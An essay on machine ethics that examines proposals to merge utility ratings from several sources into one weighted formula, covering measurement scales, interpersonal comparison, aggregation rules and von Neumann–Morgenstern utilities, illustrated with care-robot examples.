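# Merging utility ratings from several sources into one formula for machine ethics, and whether different values share a scale

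## Utilitarian machines and the numbers they need

Researchers in machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, try to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) distinguish it from the older field of computer ethics, which is about what people do with computers rather than what the machines themselves do.

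A machine that acts among people will sometimes have to choose between helping one person and helping another, or between two good outcomes that it cannot both bring about. One way to choose is to give every outcome a utility rating, a number for how good it is, and take the action with the best total. There is no agreed source for these ratings, so Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen suggested collecting them from several sources and merging them with a weighting formula, which multiplies each source's rating by a weight and adds the products. Whether the result means anything depends on what kind of numbers the ratings are, and simpler designs with only one source already had this problem.

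### A theory built into the machine

Allen and colleagues imagine a driverless train approaching five railway workers on one track and a child on the other. Someone has to decide beforehand how the train's software should use that information. They expect philosophers to propose encoding a particular ethical theory in the software and using it to rank the options, which is the top-down approach. Allen, a philosopher of science and of mind, recalled in an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010) that he had started with the technical question of whether a computer could work out what Kant's or Bentham's theory requires. The name "top down" came later, in his book with Wallach.

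The alternative is to work from the bottom up, training a machine on examples of good and bad conduct until it can sort new cases. In *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report on a 2016 seminar, Fisher, List and colleagues compared this approach with programming in explicit principles. Training doesn't require a finished moral theory, but it does require many examples labelled with the right answers, and moral philosophers disagree about those answers. A machine trained this way may also be unable to explain its moral judgments. With explicit principles, engineers can at least in theory prove that the program reasons as they intended. Stenseke, however, argues in a later thesis that moral machines should develop from the bottom up, out of the human practices in which they will work.

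Anyone who takes the top-down route must pick a theory, and utilitarianism looked the easiest to compute. Jeremy Bentham, who proposed it in the late eighteenth century, held that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, summed over everyone it affects, with each person counting equally. This is already close to a program, because it has one quantity and one instruction, to make that quantity as large as possible. With a theory made of duties, the programmer must decide what happens when keeping a promise would cause pain. Kant's categorical imperative (act only on a maxim that you could will as a universal law) is also hard to turn into a procedure.

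Economists and decision theorists had also done much of the formal work. According to Fisher and colleagues, these researchers write a utility function for each person and treat the moral choice as an optimisation problem, such as maximising expected total utility. To calculate this, they multiply the total utility in each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and add the results. An essay on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website describes consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results, as inherently algorithmic, and predicts that a machine would do the calculations more reliably and impartially than people do. Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* makes the stronger claim that other ethical systems are probably very hard to formalise. That claim comes from an advocate of one form of utilitarianism and does not account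 for the logics that other researchers have built for duties and permissions.

A clear objective can still be impossible to calculate. Allen and colleagues point out that the consequences of any action continue more or less without limit, so no program could trace them all. Engineers can reduce this problem by limiting how far ahead the program forecasts or by using approximations. They have no comparable shortcut when the forecast is complete but nobody knows what utility to assign to the outcome.

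### Gips's robot and its weights

James Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, gave an early outline of what a consequentialist machine would need. Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, began by rejecting Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, under which a fictional robot must protect humans, obey them and then look after itself. Gips thought these were laws for slaves, and he wanted robots that behaved more like ethical people. To reason from consequences, he wrote, a robot could have four things:

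1. a way of describing the present situation;
2. a way of generating the actions open to it;
3. a means of predicting the situation to which each action would lead;
4. a method of evaluating a situation for its goodness or desirability.

A care robot might find its owner on the kitchen floor and record that she is conscious and that a neighbour is at home. It would then consider whether to lift her, call an ambulance, fetch the neighbour or wait. It would forecast a result for each action, perhaps a quick recovery or a worse injury, then score the results and choose the action with the best-scoring result. Gips thought the forecasting was extremely difficult to program, but he saw the scoring as the ethical part of the system.

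For the scoring he gave a general formula:

∑ wᵢpᵢ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here pᵢ is the measure of pleasure, happiness or goodness for person i in the predicted situation, and wᵢ is the weight given to that person. Classical utilitarianism gives everyone equal weight. Other moral outlooks fit the same formula with different weights. An ethical egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, while an altruist gives himself 0 and everyone else a positive weight. Critics object that utilitarianism may increase the total by harming a few unfortunate people, and one reply is to raise the weights of those who are worse off. Gips doubted that many people live by equal weights, since few would sacrifice a close relative to save two strangers in a distant country. Most of us perhaps give more weight to people we know.

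An invented case shows how much this matters. Ann can do X, Y or Z. Each affects her, her brother Ben, and Carla, a stranger who is much worse off than either. The ratings for Ann, Ben and Carla are 8, 2 and 1 under X; 3, 8 and 2 under Y; and 1, 4 and 7 under Z.

| Outlook | Weights (Ann, Ben, Carla) | X | Y | Z | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 1, 0, 0 | 8 | 3 | 1 | X |
| Altruist | 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 | Z |
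| Utilitarian | 1, 1, 1 | 11 | 13 | 12 | Y |
| Extra weight for the worse off | 1, 1, 2 | 12 | 15 | 19 | Z |
| Extra weight for family | 1, 2, 1 | 13 | 21 | 16 | Y |

The ratings are the same in every row, yet each action scores highest in at least one. A programmer who has chosen the formula therefore still has to choose the weights. These are moral judgements too, and no measurement of happiness, however good, would supply them.

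The formula also needs a list of whose utility to add up, and leaving a person out is the same as giving that person a weight of zero. Gips asked whether women count as persons, then asked the same about strangers, people from other countries, people of other races, people who do not share one's religion, people in terminal comas, foetuses, whales and robots. Many societies once answered no for the groups early in this list, which is some reason for caution about the later ones. An action may also change how many people will ever be born, and then the sums for two actions cover different populations.

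Gips did not recommend the formula. He conceded that consequentialist theories might look the most "scientific", but said they face a tremendous problem of measurement, since it is unclear how one could predict happiness or well-being in a way that is "additive, or even comparable". Amounts of happiness are additive if their sum is a meaningful total, and comparable if one can tell which of two is larger. Comparability is the weaker condition, and Gips was unsure that even it could be met. He saw more hope in a system of moral rules, such as the ten that the philosopher Bernard Gert had proposed ("Don't kill", "Keep your promise" and so on), though he admitted that conflicts between the rules were a difficult problem.

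Later builders leaned the same way. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 49 papers that describe ethical machines in enough detail to build them. It classed 15 as deontological, meaning that the machine follows rules or duties, and only 9 as consequentialist; most of the rest mixed theories or left the choice open. Nearly all the consequentialist designs use act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its results. The survey lists defining utility among the difficulties of that approach. A designer can count survivors in a trolley problem, but other cases call for a measure such as happiness, well-being or a medical index of healthy years of life, and different measures can give different answers.

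One of the nine is Jeremy, a program from 2004 whose algorithm closely follows Bentham. For each person and each action, the user enters the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (on a scale from 2 down to −2), how many days it will last, and how probable it is. The program multiplies the three numbers and adds the products for all the people. A mild pleasure of intensity 1 that lasts three days and has an even chance of occurring is worth 1 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The arithmetic is simple, but the justification for multiplying a 1 for "mild" by a 3 for "days" is much less clear.

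### What the numbers can bear

Psychologists argued about this long before anyone tried to program ethics into a machine. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to report on whether human sensation is measurable, but after years its members still disagreed. One member held that a law relating the intensity of a sensation to the intensity of its stimulus is meaningless until someone defines what it means to add sensations, an objection close to Gips's worry about happiness. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that there are several kinds of measurement. He defined measurement broadly as assigning numerals to things according to a rule, and held that the kind of scale depends on how far one can change the numerals and still use them for the same purpose.

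On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers carries information. A common example is a questionnaire that asks how strongly you agree with a statement, from 1 to 7. A 6 means more agreement than a 5, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* observes, there is no evident reason to think the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7. Any other set of numbers that kept the same order would work equally well.

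An interval scale has equal steps, but its zero and unit are arbitrary. Temperature in Celsius is the standard example. Converting it to Fahrenheit, by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, loses no information. The conversion preserves ratios of differences but not ratios of the readings themselves. The step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and the same steps in Fahrenheit are 36 and 18 degrees. But 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 30, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 140 and 86.

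A ratio scale has a natural zero, so it makes sense to say that one amount is twice another. Weight is measured on such a scale: a four-kilogram bag is twice as heavy as a two-kilogram bag, and the ratio is the same in pounds because changing the unit only multiplies every weight by the same number.

Stevens tied these types to the statistics that a researcher may use. Strictly, one should not average ordinal data, though he granted that researchers often do so with fruitful results. Statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, have disputed how much the types should constrain data analysis. But when a sum decides what a machine does, one basic test is hard to avoid. If relabelling the ratings without losing information changes the chosen action, then the choice came from the labels.

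If Carla's ratings of 1, 2 and 7 in Ann's case are merely ordinal, 1, 2 and 3 would serve just as well. With those ratings and equal weights, Z falls from second place to last, with 8 points against 11 for X and 13 for Y. If her ratings instead form an interval scale, adding 10 to each raises all three totals by 10 and leaves the order unchanged, so an arbitrary zero does not affect the ranking as long as every sum includes the same people. But an arbitrary unit can change the order. Doubling Carla's ratings gives totals of 12 for X, 15 for Y and 19 for Z, so Z wins. The table shows the same totals when Carla's weight is 2, so a weight of 1 or 2 means nothing until the units are fixed.

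Jeremy's algorithm requires more of its numbers, because it multiplies intensity by duration. A pleasure of intensity 1 that lasts three days scores 3, and one of intensity 2 that lasts a single day scores 2. Shifting the whole intensity scale down by one, so that it runs from 1 to −3, reverses the ranking, because the first pleasure then scores 0 and the second scores 1. The program therefore needs a true zero, a feeling that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. It is not absurd to believe that such a zero exists, but the program also needs "2" to be twice as intense as "1", and a user who picks "very pleasant" from a short menu gives no evidence of that.

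### Three questions about comparison

People who object that one cannot compare such things may have any of three difficulties in mind, and answering one does not answer the others.

Suppose Ann and Ben both have a headache and there is one tablet left. Only one kind of good is at stake, relief from pain, but to give the tablet to the person who would gain more, the machine needs an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains or loses more than another. Good ratings from each of them separately do not provide it. Ann's and Ben's ratings may each form a perfect interval scale and still be like readings from a Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer with no known conversion. Equal weighting requires a common unit, so that a gain to Ann can be set against a loss to Ben. Giving extra weight to the worse off also requires comparing levels of well-being, because the machine must identify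 who is worse off.

Two kinds of value may not share a scale, even when only one person is involved. Suppose a singer must decide whether to have an operation that would end her pain but damage her voice. She may know exactly how she feels about each prospect but lack a rate of exchange between freedom from pain and her art. The two values are commensurable if both can be measured on one common scale. Gips's formula obscures this issue by using a single number, pᵢ, for each person, which presupposes that everything good in a life has already been added up. A hedonist such as Bentham can accept that, because for him pleasure is the only good. For anyone who believes in several goods, it is a large assumption, and philosophers have argued at length over whether it is true.

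For a machine that has to act, the most directly relevant question is whether it can rank the two options, which may be possible even without a common scale. If a second surgeon offers the singer an operation that relieves more of the pain and does less harm to her voice, it is the better operation, and she needs no exchange rate between the two to see that. Similarly, Euclid called two lengths incommensurable when no shorter length goes into both a whole number of times, as with the side and the diagonal of a square, yet the diagonal is plainly longer. The comparison is loose because both lines are at least lengths, whereas the values in a moral choice may have no such dimension in common.

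Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Some writers also call such options "incommensurable", which makes it easy to move from "these values have no common unit" to "these options cannot be compared". The case of the singer's second surgeon shows that this inference is invalid. The reverse inference, from incomparable options to the lack of a common scale, is valid. If every consideration for every person were on one scale, each option would have a total, and any two totals are either equal or one is larger.

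## Wallach and Allen's proposal, step by step

Wallach and Allen made their suggestion in *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* (2009), a book for general readers about "artificial moral agents", computers and robots that take moral considerations into account when they act. They did not expect a utilitarian formula to run such a machine by itself. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, their chapter on top-down morality argues that programmers cannot implement either utilitarianism or Kant's ethics, and later in the book they call top-down theorising "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions". Merging ratings would therefore fix at most one part of a design they doubted as a whole.

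Neither the review nor Wallach's article from the same year, *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, mentions merging the ratings. Both show what the authors thought of utilitarian machines, but neither specifies how many sources to use, how to rescale the ratings or how to set the weights. The six steps below are therefore a reconstruction of what any such formula needs, and Wallach and Allen may have had something looser in mind.

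### What merged ratings leave unsolved

In his article, Wallach says that calculating the net benefit of different actions is "far from trivial". The computer would need extensive knowledge of the world, human psychology and the effects of actions, and the computational load would be tremendous. In a December 2006 lecture, Wallach (2007) connected this to the frame problem, the difficulty of limiting what a program must consider before it acts. The program must also estimate whether its initial information is sufficient. He said that people are good at acting on incomplete information and computers are not, although researchers were working on this problem.

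According to an article in Yale Scientific on Wallach's work, a machine must also first recognise that it is in a morally significant situation. Collecting ratings from several sources helps only with evaluating outcomes the machine has already forecast. More ratings would not help a care robot that fails to notice its patient is frightened, or that wrongly predicts a missed dose will do no harm.

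The proposal may help more with another problem that Wallach raises. Most people would switch a runaway train onto a track where it kills one person instead of five, but few would push a large man off a bridge to stop the train, although the same number would die. A machine that counts only lives must treat the two actions alike. But if the sources rate actions as well as results, they can rate pushing the man very low, and the formula will take their objection into account. The machine is then no longer purely utilitarian, because some of its ratings depend on how a result is brought about.

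This also makes the proposal hard to classify. Seth Baum (2020) describes a top-down AI as one that starts with a specific ethical view and so does not try to find out what society thinks. A merging formula is top-down in that its programmer decides beforehand to add the ratings and maximise the total, but the values come from whoever supplies them. Wallach expected that builders would have to combine principles with learning and faculties such as emotion and social understanding, and he wrote that one cannot reduce ethics to a simple algorithm.

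The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought Wallach and Allen were too pessimistic about explicit principles. Pereira and Saptawijaya had started from judgments about trolley cases that very different populations share. They found that these judgments fit the principle of double effect, which roughly allows harm as a side effect of doing good but not as the means to it, and they programmed that principle in a logic language. The reviewer added that a robot with one job may need only a narrow morality. Ronald Arkin's design for military robots, for example, relies on the agreed international rules of war and so avoids disputes between general ethical theories.

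A care robot has a fairly narrow job too. The Yale Scientific article gives a patient refusing medication as an example of a situation that designers can anticipate and program a response to directly. The case for using a formula instead is that refusals differ. A patient may refuse a vitamin or a heart drug, calmly or in confusion, and at some point there are too many combinations for a designer to list.

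### Jeremy and its single user

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built Jeremy, a program that multiplies the intensity, duration and probability of each person's pleasure or displeasure. Unlike Wallach and Allen's proposal, Jeremy takes all its numbers from one user.

Suppose a user asks Jeremy whether a care robot should accept a patient's refusal or keep pressing him to take his medicine. The user estimates a 0.5 probability that, without the medicine, the patient will have four mildly unpleasant days of illness (intensity −1), and the same probability that his son will have two mildly unpleasant days of worry. Accepting the refusal therefore scores (−1 × 4 × 0.5) + (−1 × 2 × 0.5) = −3. Pressing him has a 0.8 probability of causing the patient one very unpleasant day (intensity −2) and does not affect the son, so it scores −2 × 1 × 0.8 = −1.6.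 Jeremy recommends pressing him because that score is higher. If the user lowered both probabilities for refusal to 0.2, accepting it would score −1.2 and Jeremy would recommend that instead.

The user makes most of the moral judgments here. He enters −1 for both the patient and the son, which is an interpersonal comparison because it treats their displeasures as equally intense. Jeremy doesn't have to reconcile different scales, because one person chose every number from the same short menu. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute essay credits the Andersons and their colleagues with showing that a machine can compute hedonistic act utilitarianism consistently, completely and practically. That is a fair description of the arithmetic, but it takes the user's estimates for granted.

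With a merging formula, a single user no longer has sole authority over the ratings. In Jeremy, a nurse's opinion that the medicine is essential can affect the result only if the user hears it and changes an estimate. When ratings are merged, the nurse is one of the sources, and her numbers go directly into the sum. This protects the patient from one user's mistakes or prejudices, but no single person has put all the numbers on a common scale.

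### Six steps and a refused dose

To use merged ratings, someone has to take these steps:

1. choose the sources;
2. elicit a rating from each source for each option;
3. rescale the ratings so that they can share a sum;
4. give each source a weight;
5. multiply each rating by its source's weight and add the products for each option;
6. choose the option with the highest total.

The formula in the fifth step has the same form as Gips's, but it combines the sources' ratings of how good an option is instead of his measures of how well each person fares.

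Suppose a robot brings an elderly man his evening medicine and he refuses it. The robot can (A) accept the refusal, (B) keep pressing him, (C) ask again in an hour, or (D) call his son. Choosing which options to list is already a moral decision, because if the designer had left out C, the robot would have had no mild way of persisting.

The designer chooses two sources, the patient and a nurse. She could have added the son, the doctor who prescribed the medicine or the company that runs the care home, and each would probably have changed the result in a different way. Leaving out a source gives it a weight of zero, as leaving a person out of Gips's sum does, and readers of the finished formula won't see the omission.

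Next, the robot needs the ratings. It may ask for them on the spot, which suits the patient, or use ratings that the nurse gave in advance for cases of this type. The designer must also decide whether the sources rate the options themselves or the outcomes that might follow. The nurse may rate C at 55 because it seems a reasonable compromise. Or she may rate a late dose at 90 and a second refusal at 20 and think them equally likely, which also gives 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 20 = 55. If the patient will in fact agree only one time in five, the same outcome ratings give 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 20 = 34. A rating of an option can therefore hide a factual mistake. Rating outcomes separately exposes the mistake, but the robot must then forecast how likely each outcome is.

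Suppose the sources rate the options directly, the patient out of 10 and the nurse out of 100. The designer skips the rescaling and gives each source a weight of 1.

| Option | Patient (out of 10) | Nurse (out of 100) | Raw sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: accept the refusal | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B: keep pressing | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| C: ask again in an hour | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| D: call the son | 5 | 0 | 5 |

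B wins by a wide margin, so the robot keeps pressing the patient. But B wins only because the nurse's scale is longer. The patient and the nurse each gave their favourite option the highest rating available, and the nurse's highest rating is ten times the patient's. The designer believes she has given the two sources equal weight, but no answer from the patient could have changed the outcome, because B would still have scored at least 100 and C, its closest rival, at most 65.

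The designer could fix this fault by putting both sets of ratings on scales of equal length, and C would then narrowly win. But this would not show that the patient's 10 and the nurse's 100 reflect equally strong reasons. The patient may be only slightly annoyed by the robot while the nurse fears for his life, or he may have deep religious objections while she just wants to finish the evening round.

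The last step also takes more thought than just picking the largest number. Allen and colleagues ask whether a machine should hand over control to humans when every option it identifies might harm someone. They also ask whether a robot should help a stranger when this delays its owner's tasks, and whether the owner should be able to decide that in the settings. If owners can change the settings of a merging formula, a care company could reduce the weight given to the patient without changing the rest of the program.

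### Too many kinds of consequentialism

Even after perfect rescaling, the sources could still be answering different questions. In *Which consequentialism?*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) point out that researchers who suggested consequentialism as an organising principle for moral machines, including Wallach and Allen, had acknowledged that its many versions are a serious challenge. Shulman et al. develop this challenge by listing versions that philosophers have proposed and discussing numerous "free variables", which are features that the general theory leaves open and about which people's intuitions conflict.

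What counts as good for a person is one such feature. In *Moral divergence*, a wiki entry on the paper, pedrochaves and Kaj_Sotala explain that a hedonistic utilitarian needs a description of experiences that runs from pleasure to pain. Someone who thinks that satisfying preferences is what matters needs a description of what people want. If the refused medicine would give the patient a more comfortable week, a hedonist may favour B and a preference utilitarian may favour A. A programmer also has to decide whether a benefit next year counts as much as one today, and whether the robot should consider the effects on other residents waiting for its help.

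Merging ratings doesn't settle what they should measure. If the patient rates the options by what he wants and the nurse rates them by what will keep him healthy, their numbers measure different things, and the sum does not clearly measure anything. The designer can instruct both to rate the patient's future comfort, for example, but then she has chosen what to measure herself before asking anyone.

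A defender of merging could take people's disagreement about how to fill in the variables as a reason to merge. The designer might treat each way of filling them in as a separate source, with its own ratings and weight. A hedonist reading and a preference reading of the case would then both have some influence. This is a reasonable way to avoid relying entirely on one theory, but the designer now has to choose weights for the readings, and people's intuitions about those will conflict too.

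The essay by Reducing Suffering suggests a different reply. Its author welcomes the need for precision because it forces people to give up intuitions that prevent a coherent ethics, and he chooses preference utilitarianism as the version to build. One attraction is that it seems to answer the complaint that a machine might follow its theory to a result nobody wants, since a machine that satisfies preferences will avoid such a result. On this view, the variables are a reason to choose carefully but no objection to consequentialism itself.

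That reply reduces the number of variables, but some remain. The author says that one must still define what a thing's preferences are. He gives stronger preferences more importance and attributes weaker forms of preference to mice and even bacteria, so his machine needs a measure of strength that applies to all of them. The patient's own preferences may also conflict, since he does not want the medicine tonight but does want to attend his granddaughter's wedding on Saturday. Every moral theory, including one made of duties, seems to have gaps of this kind once someone tries to program it. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton's objection therefore does not favour rules over consequences, but it does show that a designer cannot collect utility ratings first and leave the moral theory until later.

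### Whether asking people avoids the moral choice

Another way to handle disagreement is to treat the people involved as voters and have the machine combine their ratings. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that this moves the moral choice elsewhere instead of avoiding it. They credit the point to an earlier paper by Seth Baum, who is not the same person as Kevin Baum, the first author. They distinguish several kinds of aggregation, or ways of combining many inputs into one result.

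Value aggregation combines the morally relevant features of an option into an overall value. It may combine the welfare of several people, or different kinds of value such as privacy and truth. Social aggregation combines the judgments or preferences of different people. Uncertainty aggregation combines evaluations across the possible facts and the possible moral views, weighting each combination by its probability. Baum and Slavkovik write this last kind as

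u(a) = ∑ Pr(c, v) · v(a, c)

where a is an option, c is a possible context, v is a moral view that assigns values to options, and Pr(c, v) is the probability that this context and this view are the right ones.

A program can use the same weighted sum to combine values, people's votes or moral views, so merged ratings are ambiguous unless the designer distinguishes these. The patient's and the nurse's numbers could stand for two values, his freedom and his health, in which case the weights should reflect how important freedom is compared with health. They could be two people's votes, weighted by how much say each person ought to have. Or they could represent two moral views the designer is unsure about, each weighted by the probability that it is correct. If a designer gives the nurse a weight of 0.7, its meaning is unclear until she explains which of these she intends. A reason for the weight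 under one reading may not support it under another. For example, the nurse's greater knowledge of the drug might justify giving her more say, but it doesn't show that health matters more than freedom.

In Baum and Slavkovik's own example, changing the combining rule can change the verdict even when the assessments stay the same. A social media company must decide whether to remove or keep a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child in the Vietnam War. Removing the post has one mark in its favour, because it protects children, and one against, because a historical record is lost. Keeping it has two marks in its favour, because the photograph is historically important and in the public domain, and one against, because it exposes the child. If the company counts favourable marks, keeping the post wins by two to one. A rule that permits only options with at least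 two favourable marks also allows the company to keep it. If any unfavourable mark is a veto, however, neither option is permissible.

These rules suggest a check that the six steps lack, on whether an option is permissible. Baum and Slavkovik treat evaluating the options, deciding which are permissible, and choosing among the permissible ones as separate tasks. Without a check on permissibility, a care robot will press a patient for as long as the total favours doing so, even if he is a competent adult who has clearly said no. Baum and Slavkovik also cite a condition that the economist Amartya Sen introduced in 1970, under which some matters are for an individual to decide whatever everybody else prefers. Sen proved that no procedure can always guarantee this together with certain other attractive conditions. Still, whether to swallow a pill is a very strong candidate for a personal decision,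 and someone who accepts that would let the patient's refusal rule out B before the robot adds anything up.

Polling more people would not have produced this safeguard. If the designer asks a thousand members of the public and most side with the nurse, the robot will still press the patient. Someone also has to decide who may take part, how they express their views, how much each view counts and which rule combines them. Baum and Slavkovik regard these as moral decisions that need their own justification.

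Supporters of merging can accept nearly all of this. Baum and Slavkovik do not say that designers should stop consulting people. They hold that, without agreement on moral principles, the best one can hope for is a procedure with stated assumptions that remains open to scrutiny and revision. Their worry about hidden moral choices applies most strongly to systems that learn from human feedback, where the rule for combining people's judgments may be somewhere inside a trained model. A formula with published sources and weights is much easier to examine. The patient's son could look at the table of ratings, see that the nurse's scale is ten times as long as his father's, and object.

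## What a utility rating measures

A source asked for a "utility rating" could reasonably report several different things, because the meaning of "utility" has changed. Bentham and the utilitarians who followed him used it to mean pleasure or happiness. Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* describes how economists moved away from this meaning during the twentieth century and came to treat a person's utilities as only a convenient representation of her preferences. *Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020), a paper on the moral theory implicit in some machine learning, argues that any definition of utility has to name the type of value an agent should seek. A rating in a merging formula could stand for at least four things: pleasure, strength of preference, a judgement of someone's welfare, or a moral verdict.

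### Pleasure, preference, welfare and moral verdicts

A man in a care home asks a robot whether his sister is still alive. She died last week. The robot can tell him now or change the subject. Its designer collects four ratings out of 100, all invented for this example.

| What the rating reports | Who gives it | Tell him | Change the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| How he will feel tonight | Nurse | 20 | 70 |
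| How strongly he wants it | Patient | 90 | 10 |
| How good it is for him overall | Son | 55 | 50 |
| How right it is | Chaplain | 80 | 15 |

The patient would have a more pleasant evening if the robot changed the subject, but he wants to know. Harsanyi uses such gaps between what people want and what would make them happy to argue against the view that utility is happiness. People want real success and real affection, he argues, and would not accept an illusion of them even if they could never tell the difference. Parents who make sacrifices for their children usually aim at the children's happiness, not their own. The son is rating something else, namely what will turn out best for his father, who could still go to the funeral. The chaplain may simply think that one should not deceive people.

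If the designer adds the nurse's and the chaplain's ratings, the total is 100 for telling the patient and 85 for changing the subject. But as with the refused medicine, a sum of unlike ratings has no clear meaning. It may also count the patient's distress twice, since the chaplain presumably considered it in her rating and the nurse's rating adds it again.

Preference ratings carry the same risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports Amartya Sen's suggestion that each person has three rankings: one for narrow self-interest, one that includes sympathy for others, and one for commitments that may go against both. A son who rates the options out of sympathy has already counted some of his father's distress in his own rating.

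A total can be useful even when it combines unlike things. A school may add marks in French and mathematics, although the total doesn't measure any single ability. A designer could add ratings of comfort and honesty in the same way, provided that she says so and chooses the weights for that purpose. But she could no longer describe the total as an amount of utility, and a source who misunderstood which value he was rating would distort the total.

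### Utilities from gambles

Even if every source reports a preference, someone has to turn it into a number. When outcomes are uncertain, an order of preference is not enough, because the best choice also depends on the distances between the numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose she gives 10 to staying dry without an umbrella, 5 to carrying one, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella is then worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If her numbers are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it.

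In 1944 John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, showed how to get these distances from a person's choices between gambles. Her preferences have to meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y.
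- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a gamble that gives X with some probability to one that gives Y with the same probability, when the rest of the two gambles is identical.

If the conditions hold, one can give each outcome a utility such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

The designer finds the numbers with the standard gamble. For the patient who refused his evening medicine, the best outcome is that the robot leaves him alone, and the worst is that it keeps pressing him. The designer gives these outcomes utilities of 1 and 0. To find the utility of "ask again in an hour", she offers him a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble, in which the robot leaves him alone with probability p and otherwise keeps pressing. He takes the gamble when p is 0.9 and refuses it when p is 0.7. At 0.8 he doesn't mind which he gets, so the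 utility of being asked again is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. When he rated the options out of 10, he gave this one a 5, which is halfway up the scale. He need not have changed his mind, since the two questions are different.

Suppose the same procedure gives 0.6 for calling his son. The designer can now predict a choice she hasn't asked him about. An even chance of being left alone or having his son called is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so he should be indifferent between this gamble and being asked again. If he isn't, his preferences break one of the conditions, and the numbers don't represent them.

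The patient's choices determine these utilities except for the zero point and the unit. The designer could multiply them all by 50 and add 10, which gives 60 for being left alone, 50 for being asked again, 40 for the call and 10 for being pressed. Every prediction would stay the same, and the step from being pressed to being asked again would still be four times the step from being asked again to being left alone. Squaring the utilities would change the predictions. The squares of 0.8 and 0.6 are 0.64 and 0.36, so the even gamble between being left alone and the call would have a utility of 0.68 and being asked again 0.64, which wrongly predicts that he prefers the gamble. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction therefore produces a separate interval scale for each person, and the patient's choices don't determine how his unit compares with the nurse's.

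### Whether these utilities measure welfare

If a person's utility u, derived from gambles, rises in a straight line with her good w, so that u = aw + b for some constants a and b, with a positive, then being asked again is 80 per cent as good for the patient as being left alone, counting from the worst outcome. The philosopher Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, calls this straight-line assumption Bernoulli's Hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 work on gambling.

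Broome finds this implausible at first sight because it means that risk to a person's good is never bad in itself. If the goodness of your day depended only on the hours you spent thinking about philosophy, one hour for certain would be as good as an even chance of two hours or none. Many people would prefer the certain hour, and the patient may share their dislike of risk. His welfare might be 0 when the robot presses him, 64 when it asks again and 100 when it leaves him alone, with his utility equal to a tenth of the square root of his welfare. His utilities are then 0, 0.8 and 1, as before. The designer cannot tell from his choices alone whether being asked again is very good for him or whether he just dislikes gambling.

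This would matter a great deal when utilities are added across people. Ann and Ben feel the same moderate pain equally, and both would put agony at 0 and no pain at 1. Ann is cautious, so her choices between gambles give the moderate pain a utility of 0.9, while Ben's give it 0.6. A machine that adds utilities gives the last tablet to Ben, because relief would raise his utility by 0.4 and hers by only 0.1, so Ann loses the tablet because she dislikes risk. Kenneth Arrow objected in 1951, in a passage that Broome quotes, that treating these numbers as measures of welfare lets people's tastes for gambling govern the distribution of income. He thought the construction was useful for describing behaviour but had nothing to do with welfare.

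Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, cites a similar warning by the statistician Leonard Savage against confusing von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility with the older notion of utility in situations without risk. A robot choosing which of two residents to help first may face no uncertainty at all. More generally, the theorem shows only that one can represent a consistent person as if she maximised expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several philosophers deny that she therefore really has those utilities, since other descriptions would also fit her choices.

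Harsanyi disagreed. He wrote in 1975 that the main purpose of such a utility function is to show how much subjective importance someone gives to her various goals, and that it therefore has a legitimate place in ethics. Broome replies that this argument relies on the ordinary associations of the word "utility", whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern defined it only by its role in choices under risk.

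Broome thinks Harsanyi could have argued better. Suppose that, for the patient, being asked again is better than an even chance of being left alone or being pressed. Compared with being asked again, the gamble offers a possible gain and an equally likely loss. Since the gamble is worse overall, the loss counts for more than the gain, and one might say that this is what it means for the loss of welfare to be larger. Broome admits that this argument is weak on its own, because the gamble may be worse only because it is risky. He thinks Harsanyi's theorem about adding people's utilities makes the argument much more plausible, but one can still reject it by giving a different account of what an amount of welfare is. A designer who adds utilities from gambles as if they were amounts of welfare therefore needs a philosophical assumption that the gambles do not establish.

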